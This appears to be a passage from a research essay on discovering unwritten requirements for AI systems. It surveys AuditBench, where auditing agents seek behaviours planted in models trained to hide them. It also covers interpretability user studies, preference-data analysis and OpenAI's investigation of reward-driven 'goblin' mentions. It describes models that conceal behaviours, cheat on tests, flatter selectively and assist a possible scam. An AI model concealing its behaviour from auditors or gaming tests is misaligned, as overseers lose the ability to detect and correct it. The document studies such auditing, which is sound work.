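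Other tools used the model's internal activity. Besides sparse autoencoders, they included *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, and *steering*, which adds a pattern to that activity to change the model's answers. The table gives average success rates for some of the tools.

| What the agent could use besides conversation | Success rate |
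|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, assisted | 53.2% |
| Completing a started answer, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the benchmark in March 2026, they reported a success rate of about 37 per cent for conversation alone. The best behavioural tools found more than half of the planted behaviours. The unassisted versions of these tools did not help, so the improvement came from the many prompts that a second model wrote.

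The results for internal tools were mixed. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, five such tools averaged 46.9 per cent, against 40.2 per cent for conversation alone. With the stronger concealment training, they did worse than conversation by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and by 3.8 points on models trained on example conversations. This last group was the hardest, and no tool of any kind beat conversation on it by more than 2.1 points.

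One document-trained model with the weaker concealment training was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 with sparse autoencoders. The active features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until it noticed the bias.

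However, activation oracles led to success in 14 of the 16 runs, and two of the assisted behavioural tools in 15. In another case, the model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped, but when the agent used a tool that had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. This prompted the agent to compare the model's answers to people from different companies. With that tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations.

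### Why good evidence did not always help the agent

A tool's output can clearly point to the hidden behaviour without helping the agent find it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*, and it matters here because developers often judge an interpretability tool by its output alone.

In two thirds of the runs where the agent could ask for plain-text continuations, it never did. When it could choose the first words of an answer, it often picked words that the model would probably have produced anyway. The assisted tools worked better partly because they did not rely on the agent to keep trying or to think of good prompts.

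Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent time on these false leads. Petri's transcripts helped it recognise models that agree with users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but its success with models that withhold information to protect animals fell from 60 runs to 37. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model had a self-preservation goal.

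The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from relevant evidence. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder identified features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking whether the model was writing answers to fit the tests. It misread behavioural evidence too. Petri's summaries accurately described a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

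A specific hypothesis, such as "the model writes code that works only on the test cases", is fairly easy to check but hard to think of when the evidence points only to "programming problems". This weakens the premise that inspection can uncover unwritten requirements, because an inspector must be able to describe the model's choice in terms that a stakeholder can judge. A list of features has to be interpreted before it provides such a description. A person who knows the system's purpose might interpret the features better than an agent told only to look for hidden behaviour, but AuditBench did not test people.

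### Newer results on planted behaviours

Later work has changed the ranking of tools. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a better way of steering towards honesty. On AuditBench's document-trained models, this method found 83 to 91 per cent of the hidden behaviours, compared with 42 to 44 per cent without steering and 35 to 39 per cent with AuditBench's original steering method. The original method's poor results therefore did not reflect a limit on steering in general.

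The best behavioural tool had already found 83 to 87 per cent of behaviours in document-trained models, so the new method roughly matches it on the easier half of the benchmark. The method is also only partly a form of inspection, because the investigator uses the model's internals to change how it answers but still learns about the behaviour by reading the answers.

*WaXup* (2026) tries to train models to report their own hidden behaviours. On a set of smaller AuditBench models, it outperformed a baseline method for all four combinations of planting and concealment training. The method relies on models' accounts of themselves, so the doubts Friedl and colleagues raise about training for honesty may apply to it.

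*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) questions whether the planted behaviours are really there. The researchers decided in advance to count a model only if it showed its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed the unmodified model's by clearly more than 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 AuditBench models they checked passed. Their own method, which retrains a limited number of a model's parameters, worked on all seven.

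These versions were built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Sheshadri and colleagues had confirmed that each of their main models showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did, but that is a less demanding standard. If a behaviour rarely appears, even a good agent may miss it, and a success rate averaged over such models will make every tool look worse than it is.

Experiments on medical models also gave mixed results. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for planted biases about race, gender or age in language models trained on clinical tasks. All three internal tools tested helped it find biases about race, but steering made it worse at finding biases about age. When the auditor had only behavioural tools, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model stated its bias openly. Biases that a model acts on without mentioning are harder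 to catch this way, and are probably more like the flaws an inspector most needs to find.

### What a planted flaw cannot test

Methods that find planted flaws may not work as well on flaws that arise by accident. Planting a behaviour usually means training a finished model further on one narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small part of the model in ways people can interpret, which may make these models easier to audit than models with more diffuse problems. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise considers it unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

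Invented flaws can also make behavioural testing look worse than it is. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that the biases in the 2025 audit are artificial, so outside reviewers cannot detect them from the model's answers alone. A reader has little reason to object when an answer mentions a country's population, but a doctor would object immediately if a model sent a high-risk patient home. Stakeholders' ability to recognise bad outputs is one of the main reasons to show them what a system does, and experiments with arbitrary biases do not measure it.

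Another difference is that the investigators know there is something to find. AuditBench prompts its agent to look for a hidden behaviour, every model has one, and the agent gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. In practice, false alarms take up people's time. Suppose 5 of 100 models have a serious flaw, and an audit flags 60 per cent of the flawed models but also 20 per cent of the others. It will flag 22 models, 19 of them wrongly. Researchers can measure the false alarm rate by including models without a planted flaw, as Anthropic did in a 2026 audit that mixed three models trained to sabotage its work with two ordinary ones.

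All of these experiments also add something to a model, such as a cue, a trigger or a habit. None of them tests whether an inspector would notice that a model ignores something important, like the night work missing from the payroll records.

The largest gap in these experiments is that the experimenters decide what is wrong before the search begins, so an investigator succeeds by matching their answer. The experiments test whether someone can find and describe what a model learned, but not whether a stakeholder would recognise it as unacceptable or could turn an objection into a general requirement.

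Some of AuditBench's behaviours show why finding a behaviour is a separate problem from learning whether stakeholders object to it. One model places a high priority on animal welfare and withholds information from users who might harm animals. An animal charity might want this, while a pest-control company would probably forbid it. Another model always flatters the user "in a sensible and appropriate way", which some companies might ask for. An agent can win the auditing game by describing either behaviour correctly, before anyone has asked the people who would use the model whether they mind it.

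Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the original language model's own quirks before planting new ones. They acknowledge that an agent may therefore report a real problem that nobody planted. This kind of discovery would matter most, but the benchmark counts the audit as a failure unless one of the agent's ten guesses also matches the planted behaviour.

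## Whether people can turn what they see into a requirement

Even when an inspector has described a model's choice correctly, the argument's last two premises can still fail. These are that people can recognise a bad choice and that they can turn their objection into a requirement. People may *rationalise*, meaning they think of a reason for whatever the model does and accept it. Or they may object but write a rule that fits only the example in front of them.

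### Criteria that change as people read outputs

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners decide what counts as a good answer from a language model. For each of 100 tweets, the model had to pick out up to three well-known names and describe each name in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to mark answers as good or bad and list their criteria, and a tool turned each criterion into an automatic check.

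While grading answers, five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first rejected any answer that listed anything but proper nouns. After seeing more answers, they accepted those in which most of the items were proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," another participant said. Shankar and colleagues call this change in criteria during grading *criteria drift*.

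The study supports the idea that people discover requirements by reacting to something concrete, as they do with prototypes. But its participants read only the model's outputs, so the study is evidence for behavioural testing, not model inspection.

The study also shows why rationalisation is hard to detect. When the two participants changed "all" to "most", they may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to what the model could manage. If they had needed the answers for work of their own, that need could have shown which it was, but the researchers had supplied the task. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have stopped changing with more time, because people were adapting them to the model's answers. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they see students' common errors.

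### Noticing a mistake in a readable model

People can't object to a choice they haven't noticed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing inside a simple model helps people notice its mistakes (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats, and most of these people had a model's help. They all saw the same predictions, but some also saw the formula behind them. The simplest version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

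The formula ignored the relation between bathrooms and bedrooms. For a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so the prediction was much too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who saw only the prediction.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of showing the formula on corrections for the three-bathroom flat |
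|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning that the flat was unusual | Smaller corrections without the warning, no clear difference with it |

The researchers suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout of the flat. The fourth experiment supports this, since a one-line warning removed the difference. Showing the formula did help people predict the model's output, at least when the model had only two inputs. Understanding a model and noticing that it is wrong therefore seem to be separate skills.

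These participants were pricing flats, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who were looking for faults, found the three-bathroom case by reading the formula, and say this would have been harder with a model they could not read. Inspection may therefore work better when stakeholders get a specific question, such as "for which flats would this formula give a silly price?", than when they only see the formula next to each prediction, but the experiments did not test this.

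### Explaining away a strange pattern

Data scientists look for faults as part of their job, but many accept strange patterns. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted from 1994 American census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had tampered with the data, for instance by changing the recorded age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Six participants used the plots of an additive model, and the other five used SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

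The researchers asked about six issues and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six. Only four of the 11 questioned the jump at 38. One who accepted it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate test on the data and was completely reassured when the result agreed with the plot, although the agreement meant only that the error was in the data.

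In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, about half saw plots with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data or the model, and they rated the model as equally ready for use. Across all the groups, about two thirds leaned towards releasing the model. One of them, who had seen the genuine plots, reasoned that widowed people probably earn more because they are likely to inherit assets.

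Adebayo's testers showed similar tolerance when they recommended a dog classifier despite its odd heat maps. In both cases, participants had little at stake because nobody was going to use the model. The doctors in the pneumonia project had more reason to care, and their explanation of the asthma pattern led them to object to it. People can therefore explain a pattern without excusing it. The danger is that they stop at the explanation and never ask whether they want the model to behave that way.

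The 2020 study had no group without interpretability tools. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added one in an experiment with 119 practitioners, using the same census data and two of the same kinds of fault. People who received ready-made plots spent about a fifth as long on the task as the group without tools, and their answers were 17 per cent less accurate. Interactive tools, which let people change an input and watch the prediction, did not solve the problem. The researchers attribute this to people settling for an answer that seems good enough, which they find early when given a finished plot.

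The comparison group also had some means of inspecting its model. The researchers gave it code for ranking the inputs by importance and a link to a program that explains single predictions, but participants had to write the rest of the code themselves. The result is therefore evidence against handing people finished plots. It does not show that participants would have done better with no way to look inside the model.

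### From an objection to a rule

*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents an editor that lets doctors redraw a curve in an additive model when they object to part of it. In the paper's example, a doctor expects the risk of dying from pneumonia to rise gradually between the ages of 81 and 87, and redraws that stretch of the curve to match. The editor shows how the edit changes the model's performance and which patients it affects. The doctor can also undo the edit or record the reason for it.

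According to *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), two doctors on the research team used the editor on models of pneumonia and sepsis risk, and there were plans to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital. Their work shows that clinicians can express an objection as an edit, but it does not show that the edits lead to better decisions about patients.

An edit changes only one version of one model, so it is also not yet a requirement. The doctor's recorded reason for the edit could become one if it is worded broadly enough. "Risk should rise gradually with age" applies to every age and to the next version of the model, while "this part of the curve looks wrong" applies only to the curve the doctor was editing.

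Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and describe a better way to write such rules. One practitioner had found that *shape constraints* could express many of the expectations people have about a model. For example, a higher score on a law school admission test should never lower an applicant's rating. In symbols,

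f(x′) ≥ f(x) whenever x′ ≥ x

where x and x′ are two possible test scores and everything else about the applicant stays the same. This rule covers applicants nobody has looked at, and developers can enforce it every time they train the model. It is a truly general requirement, but Hong and colleagues do not say that anyone thought of it by reading a model. People probably expected better scores to help all along.

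Expectations can also be wrong. Another practitioner described clients' "superstitions", beliefs about their business that were mostly true but sometimes only folk wisdom. Hong and colleagues note that when a model conflicts with a person's expectations, it may not be obvious which is right, and that data scientists often rely on their own judgement to decide.

Zave and Jackson distinguish wishes from facts. The doctor's belief that risk rises gradually between 81 and 87 is a claim about the world, so good data could refute it. A law school's wish that better scores never count against an applicant is a requirement, and the school may insist on it even if the model becomes less accurate. An editor that reports only the change in performance does not separate these cases. In the pneumonia project, such an editor would have shown the right correction as a loss in performance, because asthma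 did predict survival in the hospital's records.

People can also agree on a written rule but mean different things by it. All the participants in the tweet study wanted to keep hashtags out of the answers. One meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked only for the "#" character. Its results matched the grades of the person who wanted Nike listed, but not those of the person who wanted it left out.

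People also sometimes generalize too far from one example. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people new to prompting language models gave up on potentially good prompts after a single failure, even though they had software for testing prompts systematically.

A requirement written in response to one system's behavior can suit that system better than others. The clearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how experts write reward functions, which they usually do by trying one, watching what the agent learns and adjusting it. They found that this process can produce a reward function that suits the learning algorithm used in the trials but works less well with another.

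Some of the experts' rewards also failed to describe the task. The experts tended to judge each situation by itself, whereas an agent tries to maximise its total reward. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for handing over a parcel, which ends the job, and 1 point for each minute it spends at the right door. The designer has correctly ranked a delivery above a minute of waiting, but a robot that waits for 20 minutes earns 20 points, more than it would get by handing over the parcel immediately. The experts were watching behaviour rather than inspecting a network, but someone who corrects a model one plot at a time could make the same kind of mistake.

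### What clinicians asked for once they had a prediction

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås et al., 2026) reports on an 18-month study of a Norwegian project whose system estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers asked clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the system, but the clinicians could not say, even when shown mock-ups. The developers then decided to show them predictions without explanations and wait for questions. They tested the system on nine infants with three clinicians, who saw each prediction only after deciding on the child's treatment.

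The first prediction matched the clinicians' view and led to little discussion. For the second infant, the system gave a risk of 1 per cent, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked to see what in the video the prediction was based on. The developers then spent three days observing the clinic, where clinicians who disagreed replayed a ten-second clip until they agreed. This led the developers to graph the predicted risk for each five-second stretch of video, so that clinicians could replay the parts with the highest risk.

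The clinicians found the graph useful, and the developers were surprised that nobody demanded a technical explanation. The graph shows only outputs for short pieces of video, so this was a success for behavioural testing. It revealed a requirement about what the software should show its users, but no rule about which movements the model may use.

The clinicians in this case may also have been rationalising. When the graph rose near the end of one video, they replayed that part and pointed to a clenched fist and the position of a foot. "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees," one said. But the graph showed only when the predicted risk rose, and the model might have been responding to something else. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians may project their own reasoning onto the system and so trust it too much.

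The system and the clinicians seriously disagreed only about the eighth infant. The system gave a risk of 76 per cent, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" one of them said. She watched the video again and did a further assessment, and the infant did not do very well on it. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they sensibly decided to watch the child more closely. They did not simply adopt the model's answer, but this clinician's first reaction was to doubt herself, even though she had decided before seeing the prediction. Someone who reacts this way may be slow to conclude that the model is breaking a requirement.

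### An experiment that would measure both problems

None of these studies compared the requirements people write with and without an explanation of a model. Sporsem and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Obaidi and colleagues that compared interviews, focus groups and surveys, but it did so to find out which explanations users want. They also cite a 2024 review of 30 practices for defining such needs, which concluded that most of the proposed solutions had not been tried in real projects.

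A direct test could use the pay example, in which years of experience and years since leaving school are equal for everyone in the old records. Researchers would prepare one model that uses only experience and another that uses only years since leaving school. Both fit the records perfectly, so neither model's choice is evidence of how pay ought to work. If participants move towards the choice they happened to see, they are rationalising it rather than learning from the data.

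The participants should include managers who set pay and people who have returned to work after a break. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) argues that a job title is a poor guide to what a stakeholder knows, because some knowledge comes from personal experience and is hard to write down. For example, a parent who spent five years at home may see at once that paying people by years since school counts those five years.

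The experiment would have four steps:

1. Every participant writes down what a fair pay model should do.
2. For the next half hour, some participants read the weights of one of the two models, chosen at random. Others see one model's outputs for a range of applicants. The rest answer a structured interview about pay and see no model.
3. Everyone adds any requirements they have thought of since step 1, and then says whether pay may depend on years since school.
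4. Everyone decides what pay would be fair for a new set of applicants.

The interview group shows what good questions can achieve without a model. The results support inspection only if people who read the weights add important requirements more often than people in the other groups.

To measure rationalisation, researchers can take the share of people who accept the use of years since school after seeing the model that uses it, and subtract the share who accept it after seeing the other model. If the shares are 45 per cent and 30 per cent, seeing the behaviour has raised acceptance by 15 percentage points. A negative result would mean that seeing the behaviour lowered acceptance. Researchers should calculate this separately for people who read weights and people who saw outputs, because the two may have different effects.

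To find out whether a rule fits only its example, a programmer who has not met the participant would turn each written rule into an automatic check. The researchers would then compare the check with the participant's own decisions in step 4:

gap = agreement on applicants like those already seen − agreement on other applicants

Suppose a participant sees an applicant who lost out after raising children, and writes that time spent on childcare must not affect pay. The check for this requirement might match 95 per cent of the participant's decisions about parents but only 60 per cent of those about people who had been ill or gone back to college, a gap of 35 percentage points. A rule that applicants with the same experience must get the same pay might have almost no gap. Because seeing a model can change people's criteria, the researchers should also compare each check with the decisions of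 the interview group, who never saw a model.

The test would need about 160 people for each combination of model and form (weights or outputs) to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 45 and 30 per cent. With two models, that makes 640 people, plus the interview group. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited more people than that online for their first experiment, but Kaur and colleagues had only 119 practitioners to divide among five groups. If the participants were doctors, each would therefore probably need to judge several models.

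## Feedback data and released language models

Developers of language models already collect people's reactions on a large scale. They show a person two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use many such choices to train a model. The choices work like requirements that nobody had to write, because training pushes the model towards the kinds of answer people picked. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding what a collection of choices rewards.

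### From pairs of answers to named preferences

Researchers who study feedback data often start with a suspicion, for example that people favour long answers, and then check it. This approach can't reveal a preference that nobody suspected. Movva and colleagues instead use a sparse autoencoder to generate hypotheses about what people prefer.

The method first converts both answers in a pair into text embeddings and subtracts one from the other. Much of what the answers share, such as their topic, cancels out, so the result mostly represents how they differ. For each dataset, an autoencoder trained on these differences learns 32 features, of which an average of four are active per pair. In a batch of 100 pairs, for instance, it keeps the 400 strongest of the 3,200 feature values and sets the rest to zero. Using more features made them more repetitive and harder to interpret, and barely improved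 predictions of people's choices.

A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference between the answers in a few words, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, a second language model judges which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values.

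Finally, a logistic regression estimates whether people favour the feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here z is the feature's value, which is positive when A has more of it and negative when B does, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The regression includes length because people often favour longer answers, and the coefficient of any feature common in long answers would otherwise partly reflect that preference. If α is 0, β is −0.62 and the answers are equally long, people choose A 35 per cent of the time when z is 1 and 65 per cent when z is −1, so having the feature lowers an answer's *win rate* by 30 percentage points.

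### Differences that the answers never show

The steps before the regression do not use people's choices, so developers can list the differences between answers before they pay anyone to judge them. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets in which the people who judged the answers had the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, 21 language models wrote the answers, which differed mainly in tone and in whether they addressed topics like abortion. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers to each prompt, with instructions to express diverse values. Those answers differed more in content, such as whether they discussed the environment.

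Such a list could help developers notice what the data leaves out. If the two answers in every pair are equally secular, people's choices cannot show whether they would have preferred a more traditional view. A developer who wanted the data to cover that difference could see that it is missing from the list. But they would need to have the difference in mind already, and it might be missing only because it was too rare to get one of the 32 places.

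### Preferences that developers would reject

The researchers applied the method to seven widely used datasets. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because text embeddings probably do not represent correctness. The method is therefore unlikely to reveal that people reward confident mistakes. The table shows some of the preferences found in five of the datasets. LMArena is a website where people vote on competing models' answers, and HH-RLHF is a dataset for training a helpful and harmless assistant.

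| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual descriptions | −14 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
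| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The strongest preference in LMArena was a dislike of refusals. The researchers read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that one answer had correctly refused a toxic request, while the other often contained unsafe content. People overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. HH-RLHF's annotators had the opposite preference, so a developer who combines the two datasets, as many do, may be training a model on contradictory instructions.

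Developers who want a safe model would reject the preference in LMArena's votes, but the voters presumably got the answers they wanted. The data contain only the voters' side of this conflict between stakeholders, because people whom a toxic answer might harm did not vote.

To correct the preference, Movva and colleagues reversed the choice in up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They then trained a reward model on the altered data and tested whether it gave safe answers the highest scores. It did so 46.2 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent for the reward model trained on the original votes and 25 per cent for guessing. Scores on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly. This is a large improvement for a small change to the data, but the corrected model still failed on more than half of the safety questions,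 and the researchers did not train a language model with it.

LMArena votes also determine a well-known ranking of language models. When the researchers recalculated the ratings with the reversed choices, 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The autoencoder may not have been needed to discover the problem. Researchers had already found through behavioural testing that training on LMArena data made models less safe. Another team had found the unsafe votes by having language models describe the data and then grouping the descriptions, though a different automated method had missed them. The autoencoder's main contribution was to identify the particular votes responsible so that someone could change them.

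### Why a short description can mislead

The pairs behind Community Alignment's figure of −34 for sustainability suggest that annotators disliked answers that brought up the subject when the prompt had nothing to do with it. The researchers doubted that indifference to the environment explained the figure, because 75 per cent of annotators described themselves as politically left or centre. A sensible requirement would be to leave sustainability out when it is irrelevant, but a reward model trained on these choices might learn to mark down any mention of it, even in an answer about recycling.

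The descriptions also leave out a good deal. On average, the named features predicted people's choices with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. Guessing gives 0.5, so the features account for about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and an unwanted preference might be in the remaining third.

Movva and colleagues checked the features against reasons that some annotators had written down. The method had not used these reasons. At least one active feature matched the annotator's reason in 60.4 per cent of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33.3 per cent for features chosen at random from the inactive ones. Three outside machine-learning researchers also reviewed 47 of the features that predicted choices, and rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful. Nobody asked the annotators, or people who would use the resulting model,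 whether they would accept these preferences as requirements.

Some preferences perhaps should not become general requirements. In Community Alignment, answers written in paragraphs rather than bullet points did badly overall, but an estimated 18 per cent of annotators preferred paragraphs. A developer who wrote "use lists" into the specification would ignore those annotators' preference.

This method inspects the training data, which are part of the specification, rather than a trained model, so developers can correct the data before they spend money on training. But it cannot show which patterns in the data a model will learn. In the pay example, even a thorough study of the records would not reveal the weights. The regression also finds correlations, so a feature may not be the reason for people's choices. The researchers point out that a model can still learn to rely on that feature.

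### Similar work on reward models and AI judges

Other researchers look inside the reward model itself. *SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find safety-related features in a reward model's internal activity, then uses those features to corrupt or clean up the training data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models rely too heavily on unstable features, and that a sparse autoencoder can help detect and correct this without retraining. These studies come closer to model inspection, but both start with a property the researchers wanted, either safety or stability.

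Developers also use language models in place of human annotators. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith applied several methods, including sparse autoencoders, to the judgements of three language models on more than 27,000 pairs of answers. The models favoured refusals of sensitive requests more often than people did, which earlier work had also found. Less expectedly, they marked down legal advice that recommended active steps, such as calling the police or filing a lawsuit, and a person who needs that advice might well object. *BiasScope* has a similar aim but uses a language model to search for judges' biases, so it is also possible to find them without a list drawn up in advance and without looking inside a network.

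### How OpenAI traced a habit of mentioning goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in detail an unwanted habit that nobody planted. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI usually notices a fault through a lower test score or a sudden change during training, but this habit caused neither. A single "little goblin" was harmless, and some people found it charming.

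The first investigation began in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

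Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and both users and employees noticed. OpenAI then compared different kinds of conversation and found that "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. It mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The written instructions for this personality asked for "playful use of language", which explained part of the difference. But the habit had grown with each release, so OpenAI suspected that training was reinforcing it.

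To find out, staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers the model had given to the same task during training, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without, and looked at how various reward signals had scored them. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited.

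OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, yet goblins also appeared without it. Staff tracked mentions through training and found that they had risen by nearly the same proportion with and without the personality. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward favoured a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contained goblins, and developers reused the model's answers as examples in later training. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

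OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed its frequent references to goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, so the company added an instruction to suppress these references.

### What kind of requirement the goblins broke

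The OpenAI account doesn't mention anyone reading the model's weights or internal activity. Complaints revealed the problem, and counting words and comparing scores led to the cause. Comparing the scores that a reward gives to different answers is a behavioural test of the reward. A method like Movva and colleagues' might have missed this habit, since an occasional word is unlikely to get its own feature when there are only 32. A larger sparse autoencoder inside the model might have found a feature for mythical creatures, but an inspector would still have needed a reason to think it mattered.

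ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins involved both a wrong reward and unwanted generalization. The reward for the Nerdy personality was a poor measure of playfulness because it gave high scores to answers that mentioned goblins. Training then spread the habit to other parts of ChatGPT, where that reward did not apply.

Before 2025, no one at OpenAI would have thought to write a rule about goblins. Users who found the model overfamiliar recognised that something was wrong, and the first complaints were about its manner rather than any particular word. This fits the idea of a tacit requirement.

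An instruction not to mention goblins is a narrow response to that objection. It would not have stopped the model from mentioning pigeons, and a ban on all animals would have removed legitimate mentions of frogs. A more general requirement might be that training for one personality must not change how the model writes in the others. Developers could test this for any habit by comparing answers with and without the personality's instructions. Stakeholders also disagreed about whether the goblins were a fault at all, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction and bring the goblins back.

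### Conversations in which the user's mood worsens

The goblin investigation depended on people noticing a pattern and reporting it. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), Hannah Sheahan describes how OpenAI uses language models as judges to look for failures that users may not report. The models process past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, and pick out those in which the user becomes more frustrated, upset or discouraged. They then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and group similar cases.

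OpenAI compared the results with its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the spec, but that rate could still be low. For example, if 2 per cent of other conversations contained a violation, about 4 per cent of these would, and the judges would have to sort through 96 conversations without a violation for every four with one.

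In one example, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data without making clear whether to delete cells in certain columns or entire rows. ChatGPT assumed entire rows and did not suggest a backup, and the user replied with surprise and annoyance that all their data had gone. The user had surely wanted to keep the rest of the data but had not thought to say so, and the ambiguity became clear only from the result. The Model Spec already included an instruction to ask clarifying questions when appropriate, so the company had a rule for the situation even though the user's request was incomplete.

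Another user became annoyed because ChatGPT ended almost every message, including eight in a row, with the same offer to continue instead of doing the obvious next thing. None of these messages would look bad alone, so a test that judges one answer at a time would probably miss the problem. Sheahan classes this as a borderline violation of a rule against redundant text. That rule does not mention repeated offers, but someone could now write one that does.

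Sheahan suggests that cases like these can reveal gaps in the Model Spec, but does not report that any of them led to a change in the document. Most of the published examples broke rules the Model Spec already contained. The study therefore supports the claim that users' reactions can expose violations more strongly than the claim that they can expose missing requirements.

A user's mood is also a limited guide to other people's interests. In one conversation, ChatGPT gave a user advice on how to make a girl cry. The judges noticed because the user became anxious about whether she would reply, but the relevant part of the Model Spec was meant to protect her. In another, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, which may have been part of a romance scam. The judges examined it because the pleas for money sounded distressed. Sheahan calls the detection fortunate, and a scammer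 who sounded cheerful might have escaped notice. The judges could also mistake a correct refusal for a failure because it frustrated the user.

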